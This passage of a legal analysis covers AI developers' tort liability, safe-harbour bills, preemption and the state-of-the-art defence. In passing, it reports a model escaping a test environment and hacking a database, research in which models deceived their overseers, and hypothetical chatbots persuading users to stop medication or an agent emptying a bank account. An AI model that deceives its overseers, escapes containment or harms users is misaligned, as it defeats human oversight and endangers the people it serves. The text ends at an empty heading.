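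For AI, the protection that compliance gave would depend largely on how firmly a federal law settled what developers must do. Suppose Congress required every developer to publish a safety framework but let each choose its own safeguards. An injured person would cite *Wyeth*, since the law would have let the developer add another filter. The developer would cite *Geier* and argue that Congress wanted it to have the choice. The developer would probably have the harder case, because the Supreme Court held in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) that a regulation offering a choice preempts state claims that would restrict it only if preserving that choice was a significant aim of the regulation.

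### If the company misled the regulator

Legislatures that protect companies for satisfying a regulator usually make an exception for companies that deceived the regulator. Michigan's exception applied if a drug maker had intentionally withheld or misrepresented required information and the FDA would have refused or withdrawn approval had it received accurate information. A drug maker also lost protection if it bribed an official.

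The exception proved hard to use. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court had ruled that injured people cannot sue a company for defrauding the FDA, because policing such fraud is the agency's job. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst* (2004), a federal appeals court applied that reasoning to Michigan's shield and let plaintiffs invoke the exception only if the federal government itself had found fraud. Another appeals court disagreed in 2006, in a case about a diabetes drug, and the Supreme Court split four to four on review in 2008. In most cases, therefore, Michigan patients could not use internal documents to prove that the exception applied.

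Preemption rules put more of the burden on the company. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court said that a drug maker can show the FDA would have rejected a warning only if it fully informed the agency of the reasons for the warning and the agency told the company it would not approve it. A candid record therefore helps the company if it sent that record to the regulator, while a study it withheld hurts its defense.

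The exceptions assume that a regulator examined the evidence and made a decision. Several AI proposals would protect any developer that publishes the right documents, without any official decision. A plaintiff would not need an agency to find fraud, but would also have no approval to challenge. The dispute would be over whether the documents met the statute's conditions.

### Five measures for AI

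Illinois, Texas, Colorado and Congress have considered protections for AI developers that document their compliance, but only the Texas law is in force. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed another such protection in 2025.

| Measure | What the developer must document | Who checks it | Claims barred | What defeats the protection | Status in December 2026 |
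|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA) | Nothing in advance; later, how it found or fixed a violation | Attorney General | State penalties only | For the presumption, contrary evidence | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Risks, uses and limits of "high-risk" systems | Attorney General, on request | State enforcement only | Contrary evidence, or failure to cure the violation | Replaced before it took effect |
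| Illinois SB 3444 | A safety protocol and a report on each model | Nobody, if the developer relies on publication | Claims over disasters above a threshold | Intent, recklessness, or failure to publish the documents or follow the protocol before release | Stalled in the state Senate |
| Federal RISE Act | A model card, a model specification and guidance for professionals | Nobody in advance | Claims over errors when licensed professionals use AI | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, misrepresentation, or missed updates | In a Senate committee |
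| Ball's proposal | Whatever a licensed private body requires | That body, supervised by government | Tort claims over customers' misuse | Recklessness, gross negligence, deceit, or loss of certification | A proposal |

### Texas and Colorado protect developers only from the state

TRAIGA seems favorable to developers that test their systems. It prohibits a few practices, such as developing a system that intentionally aims to encourage suicide or crime, and violations that cannot be cured carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each. But the statute (Texas Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Protection*, 2025) presumes that a defendant used reasonable care. A defendant is also not liable if it discovers a violation through feedback from others or through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The same protection applies to a violation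 discovered through an internal review if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar framework.

These protections do not extend to tort suits. The presumption concerns reasonable care "as required under this chapter", and the testing defence applies only in "an action under this section", meaning the Attorney General's suit for penalties. Suppose a red team found that a chatbot encouraged self-harm, and the developer released it without a fix. The red team's report might be a complete defence if the state sued, but it would be evidence that the developer knew of the problem if a dead user's parents sued for negligence.

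The drafting is odd in other ways too. TRAIGA's main prohibitions for private companies depend on intent, so it is unclear what a presumption of reasonable care adds. The presumption is probably left over from an earlier bill that imposed a duty of care. It is also unclear how a company could discover its own intent by testing. The testing defence does not expressly require the company to fix what it finds, though a judge might well read that duty into it. A separate provision gives every violator 60 days to cure the problem and document the cure before the state can sue.

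TRAIGA may still affect injury claims indirectly. It "does not provide a basis for" a private right of action, and a developer could argue that this also stops a plaintiff from using a violation to establish negligence per se. An ordinary negligence claim would survive because it does not depend on TRAIGA.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 had a similar design, but it also required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Those that produced the required documents were presumed to have taken reasonable care. The act also gave companies an affirmative defence for violations found by testing if they cured the violation and followed a recognised risk framework. It expressly limited both protections to the Attorney General's enforcement actions.

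Colorado never tried this out, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so documents can no longer help a company satisfy it. The law also drops compulsory risk programmes and annual impact assessments (Mondaq, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189 Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). It focuses on telling people about automated decisions and giving them rights over the outcome. It also voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of automated decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

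### What the Illinois bill would have bought

SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, goes much further because it would bar claims by injured people. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the developer of a frontier model "shall not be held liable for critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if the developer has published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

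OpenAI testified in favour of the bill. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, warned of "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and wanted state laws to lead towards a federal system, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). A spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

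The act's text supports the first reason fairly well. A developer with a suitable protocol can qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's requirements for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Compliance with another state's substantially similar framework also counts as compliance with the act. The act would lapse if federal rules overlapped with it. But a legislature could write these provisions without protecting anyone from lawsuits. California and New York, for example, have broadly aligned their laws while keeping tort claims intact.

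The claim about reducing risk is weaker. SB 3444 offers immunity to developers that make certain disclosures but does not require any developer to make them, so any effect on safety has to come from the wish to qualify. The largest developers must already publish safety frameworks and model reports under California's SB 53. If Illinois courts accepted that law as substantially similar, these companies could obtain immunity without doing any additional safety work.

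Critics focused on how little developers would have to do to qualify for the shield. In Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, called the requirement "very weak" and the protection near total. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The underlying objection is that publishing a report does not show that the report, or the testing behind it, is adequate.

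The text largely supports the critics on this point. The protocol must contain a "high-level summary" of seven matters, including tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. No provision specifies how thorough a test must be or where a threshold must lie. The developer must describe actions it "may take" if a model crosses a threshold, but need not promise to take any of them. It must state whether it will use outside assessors, but need not use them. The transparency report must summarise the results and the steps taken in response, but the results need not be good. The developer may redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information.

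Nobody is responsible for checking these documents before a disaster. The EU and federal routes involve some outside scrutiny, though the federal route requires only access and evaluation, not a passing result. The bill forbids false statements in the certificate that a developer using the federal route files with the Attorney General, but it has no matching rule for the protocol or the report. A plaintiff could still argue that a false summary of test results is not a summary at all, and so does not meet the condition for immunity.

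The critics overlook the condition that the developer must have "adhered" to its protocol before releasing the model. After a catastrophe, a court would have to decide whether it had, and the unredacted protocol and test logs would be relevant evidence. If the developer had promised three rounds of biosecurity tests and run one, it would lose the shield. But a vague protocol is easier to follow than a precise one, so the condition gives developers a reason to promise little. The condition also doesn't cover what developers do after release. A developer could describe a system for monitoring its model, switch that system off a week after launch, and remain protected unless doing so was reckless.

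A plaintiff's main remaining option is to prove recklessness, which, like punitive damages, would usually depend on internal documents showing that managers knew of the danger. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected in Munis's article that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on fault. Courts have not yet decided whether building frontier models is such an activity. But SB 3444 would also bar ordinary negligence claims, so a developer that carelessly failed to look for a danger would be better protected from lawsuits than one that found the danger and released the model anyway.

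The thresholds produce stranger results. If a model helped someone make a weapon that killed or seriously injured 99 people, their families could sue the developer for negligence, but they could not if there were 100 victims. The shield also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing, so a small company whose cheaper model caused the same disaster would have no protection. A new model may qualify without new documents if the developer does not reasonably foresee any material difference from a model it has already evaluated in a similar way.

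The Price-Anderson Act already limits liability for nuclear accidents in the United States, but it also sets up insurance pools funded by the industry. PPC Land reports that these pools paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Nuclear plants are also closely regulated. SB 3444 has neither a compensation fund nor a regulator with power to stop a model's release. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested compulsory insurance as a better first step, because it would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are.

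The safe harbour soon lost political support. Cunningham said in April that "sweeping liability relief" was highly unlikely to survive. In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that OpenAI did not support the safe harbour, the bill's central provision, and had not addressed it when testifying for the bill. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports this testimony and says the sponsor had called SB 3444 "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a rival bill, SB 315, which became the state's audit law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it in July (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

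SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). It will lapse when the current legislature ends in January 2027. Even if Illinois had passed it, its liability shield would have applied only to claims governed by Illinois law. A pandemic that began in Chicago would soon have victims in other states, and courts there could apply their own law.

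### Professionals and private inspectors

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would create a national immunity, though for a narrower group of claims. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the bill on 12 June 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, 2025). The immunity would cover errors by AI systems that "learned professionals", such as doctors and lawyers, use to serve clients. The professionals would remain responsible for their own decisions. The theory is that a trained person who knows a tool's limits can catch its mistakes, much as a doctor is expected to understand a drug before prescribing it.

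The developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's training, performance and known limitations, and a specification of how the model should behave. LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) explains that the developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. These redaction rules are much stricter than SB 3444's. The developer would also have to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or identifying a significant way the model fails, according to Particle.news's *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits*. A firm that found a serious failure and did not disclose it would put its immunity at risk. However, nobody would approve the documents in advance, and a developer would not have to update them for a failure it had not identified.

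PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as in the Senate Commerce Committee, where it has been since its introduction. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Ball's proposal deals more directly with who checks compliance. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and inspect the developers that chose to join. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. The private body could withdraw a developer's certificate, and the government could withdraw the licence of a body that ignored violations.

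This plan would answer the objection to SB 3444 only if the inspectors were strict. Developers would choose their inspector and presumably pay it, and they might prefer a lenient one, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2008. Ball's answer is that a lenient inspector could lose its licence, but that threat works only if a government commission can recognise poor inspection before a disaster. No American legislature has adopted the full plan. According to Transformer, Connecticut's General Assembly passed a bill in 2026 for a voluntary pilot of "Independent Verification Organizations". The pilot may produce some evidence about how such bodies behave.

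None of these five measures would have stopped the suit by the chatbot user who suffered liver failure. The Texas and Colorado protections do not apply to injury claims, and SB 3444 applies only to much larger disasters. Ball's safe harbour covers misuse, but the user asked an ordinary question about medicines. The RISE Act would matter only if a professional, such as a pharmacist, had consulted the chatbot on the user's behalf. The developer's immunity might then depend on whether its model card had disclosed the failures in its tests.

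### Federal preemption remains a proposal

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law that generally preempts state AI laws or tort claims against AI developers. In March, the White House published a framework urging Congress to override state AI laws, but the framework has no legal force. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

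Overriding state AI laws does not necessarily override tort law, because negligence applies to everyone, while a statute like SB 53 is written for AI. Ball has also drafted a federal bill with a three-year moratorium on certain state laws aimed at AI. In *OpenAI's descent into slop*, Hashim quotes Ball's explanation that the bill recognises that existing common law applies to AI systems.

The wording of a preemption clause could decide whether injured people can sue under state law. In *Riegel*, a ban on state "requirements" was enough to block tort claims. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a ban on any state "law or regulation" about boat safety did not block them. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by stating that injured people may still sue, though after *Geier* even that might not save every claim. Injured people would fare worst if Congress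 created a federal duty of care that only the government could enforce and also displaced state negligence law, because a developer could then breach the duty without having to compensate the people it harmed.

A federal power to block models might also help developers in state courts. Section 82.008 of the Texas code has a second presumption for products that a federal agency approved for sale after full consideration of their risks and benefits. If an agency had to approve each frontier model before release, developers could try to claim this presumption. They would have a much weaker argument if the agency could block a model but did not.

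## The defence that nobody could have known

A developer that no statute protects can still argue that nobody could have known about the danger when it released the model. American lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defence, and Europeans usually call it the development risks defence. Courts ask what an expert could have discovered. That may weaken the defence for the developer of a frontier model, because it employs many of the experts on that model, though even the people who train a model often cannot predict how it will behave.

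Lawyers use "state of the art" in several senses. Suppose a chatbot developer screens for users in crisis with a simple keyword filter and calls the filter state of the art. If it means that every competitor uses the same filter, it is describing common practice, which courts have not treated as a complete answer since *The T.J. Hooper*. If it means that nobody could have built a better filter at a tolerable cost, it is describing the best feasible technology, and the plaintiff will look for a safer alternative design. The developer is making a claim about the limit of knowledge only if it means that nobody could have known chatbots endangered such users.

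Evidence that supports one of these arguments may not help with another. As the cases collected by Hurwitz and Lu illustrate, a later standard may help prove what was feasible but is weak evidence of what the industry knew. Statutes sometimes combine the different senses of the phrase. Arizona's definition covers both the knowledge that existed and what was reasonably feasible. In Britain, the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) uses the phrase for another rule, that a product is not defective just because a similar product supplied later is safer.

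### American courts expect an expert's knowledge

An American manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that its staff were unaware of a danger. Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969 and developed fatal lung disease. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the manufacturers and held them to the knowledge and skill of an expert. A manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries about its product and test it as thoroughly as the danger warrants. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability likewise treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. In principle, then, a developer gains nothing by skipping a test that any careful developer would have run.

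Some dangers might escape even an expert who tested carefully. New Jersey's Supreme Court gave two different answers to that problem within two years.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos companies argued that when they sold their insulation, nobody knew or could have known that it endangered the workers who handled it. The workers disputed this, but the court rejected the defence without settling the dispute. It ruled that strict liability depends on the product, not on whether the manufacturer was at fault, so the companies were liable for failing to warn even if nobody could have discovered the danger. The court reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices. It also doubted that juries could sensibly decide what more research might have discovered decades earlier. Finally, it noted that what is known about a product's dangers depends partly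 on how much the industry spends on safety research, so companies that must pay for undiscovered dangers have a reason to look for them.

*Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) concerned an antibiotic, Declomycin, that permanently stained the teeth of Carol Feldman, who took it as a small child in the early 1960s. This time the court held that a drug maker must warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, given the information reasonably available at the time. It limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances, which in practice meant asbestos. But it made the manufacturer prove that the information had not been available, since the manufacturer was in the best position to know. It also held that a company that learns of a danger after it starts selling a drug must warn doctors as soon as it reasonably can. Lederle had received reports of stained teeth by the end of 1962, while Feldman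 was still taking the drug.

Most American courts now reach the same result as *Feldman* on unknowable dangers, though many leave the burden of proof with the plaintiff. Hawaii's Supreme Court followed *Beshada* in 1987. California's took the majority view in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), which limits strict liability for missing warnings to risks that were known, or knowable in light of the best prevailing scientific knowledge. In California, a manufacturer that knew of a risk cannot avoid this liability by arguing that a reasonable company would have thought a warning unnecessary.

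The objection to *Beshada* is that nobody can take precautions against an unknowable danger, so liability for it compensates victims without making anyone more careful. The court replied that few dangers are unknowable, and that many remain unknown because nobody paid for the research. This argument is stronger for AI than for most products, because a frontier developer greatly influences what anyone could know. It controls access to its model, decides which tests to run and often sees the results first.

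### The European defence step by step

Like *Beshada*, European law does not require an injured person to prove carelessness, but it gives the manufacturer a defence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The 1985 directive had a similar defence, and the main ruling on its meaning comes from a dispute about British law.

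Section 4(1)(e) of Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 worded the defence differently. A producer had to show that, given the state of knowledge, a producer of similar products could not have been "expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission sued, arguing that this wording let a producer escape liability by showing that it had taken its industry's standard precautions, which would turn strict liability into ordinary negligence.

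In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that a producer using this defence must prove that the scientific and technical knowledge accessible when the product went into circulation could not have revealed the defect. The test covers all such knowledge, up to the most advanced, so an industry's customs and safety standards are not decisive. A chatbot company could not excuse overlooking a finding in psychiatry on the grounds that AI engineers don't read psychiatry journals. The particular producer's actual knowledge doesn't matter either, because the law presumes that it was informed. The court accepted that accessibility would be hard to interpret and left the difficulties to national courts.

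The Commission still lost. The British act put the burden of proof on the producer and placed no limit on the level of knowledge that counted. The Commission had not cited any British judgment that misapplied the act, and the act required judges to read it in line with the directive. The British wording survived on the assumption that they would do so.

The new directive adds the word "objective", and its preamble confirms that the standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company knew. The defence covers only defects that nobody could have discovered, so a developer that knew about a defect cannot rely on this defence, even if no fix existed.

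Member states can remove the defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg abolished it for all products, and Spain abolished it for food and medicines. Article 18 of the new directive lets countries keep such rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A country may also adopt new ones, but only for specific categories of product, and the rules must serve the public interest and go no further than necessary. It must first wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government could, for example, try to exclude the defence for companion chatbots. If it succeeded, developers would be liable there for dangers that nobody could have discovered.

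### Dangers that are known but undetectable

AI developers often know that a model sometimes misbehaves but cannot predict which conversation will go wrong. The English High Court considered a similar problem in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), where the claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for much of the period no test could identify the infected bags.

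Mr Justice Burton held the authority liable. As the digest *A and Others v National Blood Authority and Another* summarises the ruling, a supplier is liable for a known defect even if nobody can tell which products have it and nothing can be done about it. The public was entitled to expect clean blood, and nobody had told patients otherwise. The development risks defence failed because it covers only unknown dangers, and the authority had kept supplying blood despite a known one. Germany's highest civil court had reached a similar result in a 1995 case about an exploding mineral-water bottle, which BIICL's *A and Others v National Blood Authority and another* lists among the authorities cited.

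By this reasoning, a developer that knows its chatbot encourages delusions in about one long conversation in a thousand cannot claim that the danger was undiscoverable because it cannot predict which one. The developer might do better to argue that the chatbot is not defective. Unlike an infected bag of blood, which differs from a normal one, a chatbot runs on the same model for every user, and users may expect it to make some mistakes. High Court judges have also moved away from part of Burton's approach, holding in two cases about artificial hips, in 2016 and 2018, that whether a risk was avoidable can be relevant to whether the product was defective.

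They were free to disagree because Burton's ruling never went to a higher court. According to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, the government accepted that an appeal might have clarified the law but did not want to put the claimants through further uncertainty.

### When the developer can still update the model

Under the 1985 directive, the relevant date was when the producer put the product into circulation. That works for products that stay the same after sale, such as kettles, but a developer can change a chatbot every week. The new directive therefore uses the period during which the product remains within the manufacturer's control, and it defines control to include the ability to supply software updates.

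Suppose a company releases a model in January, university researchers publish a new danger in May, and the model injures a user in that way in July. Under the old rule, the developer could rely on the state of knowledge in January. Under the new one, it probably has to show that the danger was still undiscoverable in July, because it could have updated the model until then. The wording leaves some doubt, since Article 11(1)(e) refers to the time of release "or" the period of control, but the preamble mentions only the period of control. The relevant period presumably ends with the injury, because a later discovery could not have helped prevent it.

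Two other provisions of the European Union's directive have a similar effect. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after release, but not if the cause was software within their control or the lack of an update needed for safety. If the manufacturer keeps control of a product after release, its safety is assessed under Article 7 as of the moment that control ended. In developers' favour, the release of a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

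This applies less clearly to models that users download and run themselves. The developer can publish an improved version but cannot make anyone install it. The definition of control requires only the ability to supply an update. This suggests that a company selling such a model could remain responsible for years, though a court might hesitate to go that far.

American law reaches a similar result by different reasoning. Under section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a seller may have to warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale. Whether it must do so depends on how serious the danger is, whether the seller can identify the people at risk, and whether a warning would reach them and be useful. A company that sold ladders for cash has a good excuse for not contacting its customers, but a chatbot developer can put a message on every user's screen. If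 the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can also withdraw the model. A plaintiff could argue that keeping a dangerous model online is a new act of negligence each day.

Britain has kept the Consumer Protection Act since leaving the EU, and the act still judges the defence as of the time of supply. It covers "goods", so it may not apply to a purely online chatbot. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, is reviewing both points. The review's terms of reference, as quoted by the law firm Freshfields, include whether the state-of-the-art rule needs to change because much software can be "updated over time". In *Product liability*, its project page for a consultation running from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, the commission provisionally proposes to treat AI systems as products and to keep the existing defences, with updates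 for digital products. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, so any change in the law is some way off.

### One unpublished test

The rules differ most when a company has discovered something that outside science doesn't know. Suppose that in March a developer simulates three months of daily conversations between its chatbot and each of 300 users. In 12 cases the chatbot gradually persuades the user to stop taking epilepsy medication. No outside researcher has reported anything like this. The developer keeps the result on file, tells nobody, and releases the model in April. A rival's chatbot has the same fault, but the rival has never run such a test. In August each chatbot persuades a user to stop taking medication, and both users are injured in seizures.

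| Rule | The developer that found the danger | The rival that never tested |
|---|---|---|
| American negligence | Cannot call the danger unknowable | Depends on whether reasonable testing would have revealed it |
| Failure to warn in California, under *Anderson* | Cannot call the danger unknowable | Depends on whether the best prevailing scientific knowledge made it knowable |
| *Beshada*, where courts still follow it | No defence | No defence |
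| Article 11(1)(e) of the EU directive | Probably no defence | A possible defence, if it proves that accessible knowledge could not have revealed the fault |
| UK Consumer Protection Act, if it applies | Probably no defence | A possible defence, if nobody could expect a similar producer to have discovered the fault |

American courts hold manufacturers to at least an expert's knowledge, and a company that knows more than other experts must act on what it knows. The developer can still argue that releasing the model was reasonable, but it will have trouble explaining why it did not warn people with epilepsy.

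In Europe, a developer could keep its finding secret and then argue that the knowledge was inaccessible. The argument sounds perverse but has some support in the texts. The defence depends on accessible knowledge, and the preamble disregards what the company itself knew. In the blood case, Burton considered an example from the European court's Advocate General, who had contrasted research in an international English-language journal with research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. According to Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment*, Burton took the Manchurian example to mean unpublished research "retained within the laboratory or research department of a particular company", which would not count as accessible. Read literally, that would cover the developer's secret finding.

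A court would probably reject this argument. The accessibility requirement makes sense as protection for companies that could not have obtained the information, but this developer had the report on its own servers. The report also shows that the developer's own test found the fault in March. That test is the best evidence against the developer, which has to prove that nobody could have discovered the fault at that time.

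The rival has a better case, because it could not have read a secret report. But it would also have to show that accessible methods could not have revealed the fault. If the test needed only ordinary simulated conversations and a few days of computing, the knowledge needed to find the fault was already available, and the rival had not used it. If the test relied on a secret technique for examining the model's internal workings, the defence is much stronger. Hurwitz and Lu observe that knowledge tends to be proprietary in the early stages of a technology, so such disputes seem likely for AI.

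If the developer publishes its result in June, the defence becomes much weaker for its rival, because by August any competent expert would know to look for the fault and the rival could still have updated its model. The developer's own position barely changes, since it already knew about the fault. Publication by one company can therefore remove the defence for the whole industry without bringing that company any legal benefit.

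### How much does published research reveal?

For several serious kinds of harm, developers have already published enough to make the general danger hard to deny. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them could. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked another company's database, and that company published a technical timeline. In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models, published experiments in which models from several companies sometimes deceived the people overseeing them to pursue a goal. After these publications, no frontier developer could plausibly claim that an expert would have had no reason to consider misuse or deception.

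A general warning does not make every harm knowable. American negligence law usually requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, not the chain of events that led to it, so the plaintiff's lawyer will describe the danger broadly and the developer's lawyer will describe it narrowly. By the end of 2024 it was public knowledge that models sometimes deceive their overseers, but not that a particular model would falsify dosage records when a hospital asked it to cut costs. The plaintiff would need to connect the two, for example by showing that the published work would have led a careful developer to run a test that caught the fault.

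In *Feldman*, medical journals had linked other tetracycline drugs to stained teeth before Carol Feldman took Declomycin, and her side argued that this should have alerted Lederle to the same risk in its own drug. Similarly, research on one language model can put the developers of other models on notice, particularly if they train their models in similar ways. The inference is weaker if the researchers used an artificial scenario, or if other models did not show the behaviour.

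Under the European test, a published test method may do more to defeat the defence than a published result. A paper reporting that one company's model deceived its testers gives other developers a reason for concern. If the paper also includes the test scenarios and code, other developers can run them on their own models, which makes it very hard for them to prove that the fault could not have been discovered.

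### Developers have not pleaded that their models are unpredictable

Ramakrishnan looked for a case in which an AI developer had answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it, and found none, even though people often describe AI as unpredictable. The developers had all pleaded that they took reasonable precautions. The first suits mostly concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or violence, and few have got far, so the finding covers only early pleadings and doesn't show what would persuade a judge. Companies may plead differently when an autonomous agent does something really strange.

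Developers have good reasons to be reluctant to use this defence. A company that calls its product unpredictable is likely to be asked why it released the product to millions of people. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite punitive damages by admitting that it released a dangerous model whose risks it could not reduce.

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised the Illinois bill, argues that negligence law concerns missing precautions, so it does not cover harms from emergent behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. He therefore wants strict liability for frontier AI. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Courts sometimes refuse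 to let juries decide whether engaging in an activity at all, such as driving, was negligent, but Ramakrishnan doubts that they would be so deferential to a developer that released a potentially dangerous model.

Which of them is right depends largely on what the developer could not predict. If it knew there was a substantial chance of serious misbehaviour but not what form it would take, Ramakrishnan has the better argument, because a reasonable company can decide not to run a known risk. If experts had good reason to think the model was safe and were wrong, negligence law offers the victim little, and Weil's case for strict liability is at its strongest. As researchers document more dangers, developers will less often be able to claim that experts had good reason to think a model was safe.

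A California statute, AB 316, has ruled out one version of the argument since 1 January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. For example, a company whose agent emptied a customer's bank account cannot defend itself by saying that the agent made its own decision.

The state-of-the-art defence remains available because AB 316 still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The company in the bank case could use its test results to argue that no expert would have foreseen the theft. Judges may find it hard to separate the permitted argument from the forbidden one when a developer says that the behaviour emerged during training and nobody intended it. That statement is relevant if it helps show what an expert could have foreseen,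 but AB 316 bars the developer from using it to shift the blame to the model.

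## How internal documents prove knowledge and raise damages

An engineer's memo about a danger can help an injured person win a lawsuit and can increase what the company has to pay. Compensation depends on the injury, so a user with liver failure has the same medical bills whether the developer was careless or knowingly ignored the risk. But a memo showing that managers knew of the danger may also lead to punitive damages.

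### What each document helps to prove

| What the plaintiff wants to prove | Documents that help | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The harm was foreseeable | Test reports and incident logs from before the injury | Negligence and failure to warn; also needed for most punitive claims |
| A safer design was feasible | Prototype tests, cost estimates, an engineer's rejected proposal | Negligence and design defects; a very cheap fix also supports punitive damages |
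| The product caused the harm | Studies of users, root-cause analyses | Liability of every kind |
| The company consciously disregarded the danger | Minutes or emails showing that managers knew and chose not to act | Mainly punitive damages |

Causation is often the hardest of these to prove from a company's files. An internal study may show that a product harms some users, but the plaintiff has to prove that it harmed the particular user in the case. Suppose a developer's survey finds that its heaviest chatbot users are unusually lonely. The chatbot may have isolated them, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The survey would still give the developer a reason to investigate, so it could be strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable but weak evidence that the chatbot caused it.

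Managers' knowledge is not always relevant to liability. If a plaintiff claims only that a product was less safe than consumers expect, the jury judges the product, and a memo about its flaws may add little. Plaintiffs usually claim negligence as well, which makes the memo relevant. Many states let a defendant ask for a trial in two stages, so that jurors decide on liability before they hear evidence that concerns only punitive damages. But a memo that helps prove foreseeability belongs in the first stage, so jurors will already have seen it when they consider punitive damages.

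Who read the memo also matters for punitive damages. Under California law, the malice must generally come from, or be approved by, an officer, director or "managing agent" of the company, someone with real authority over its policies. If an engineer writes to a colleague that a chatbot is dangerous, the message proves what the engineer knew. The plaintiff still has to show that the warning reached someone senior enough, so a distribution list or calendar entry can matter as much as the message itself.

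Internal documents often describe dangers to thousands of people, but the US Supreme Court has restricted how juries may use that evidence. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that jurors may consider the risk to others when they judge how reprehensible a company's conduct was, but may not punish the company directly for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit. Jurors may find that distinction hard to apply to a report that predicts 180 deaths.

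### The evidence against the Ford Pinto

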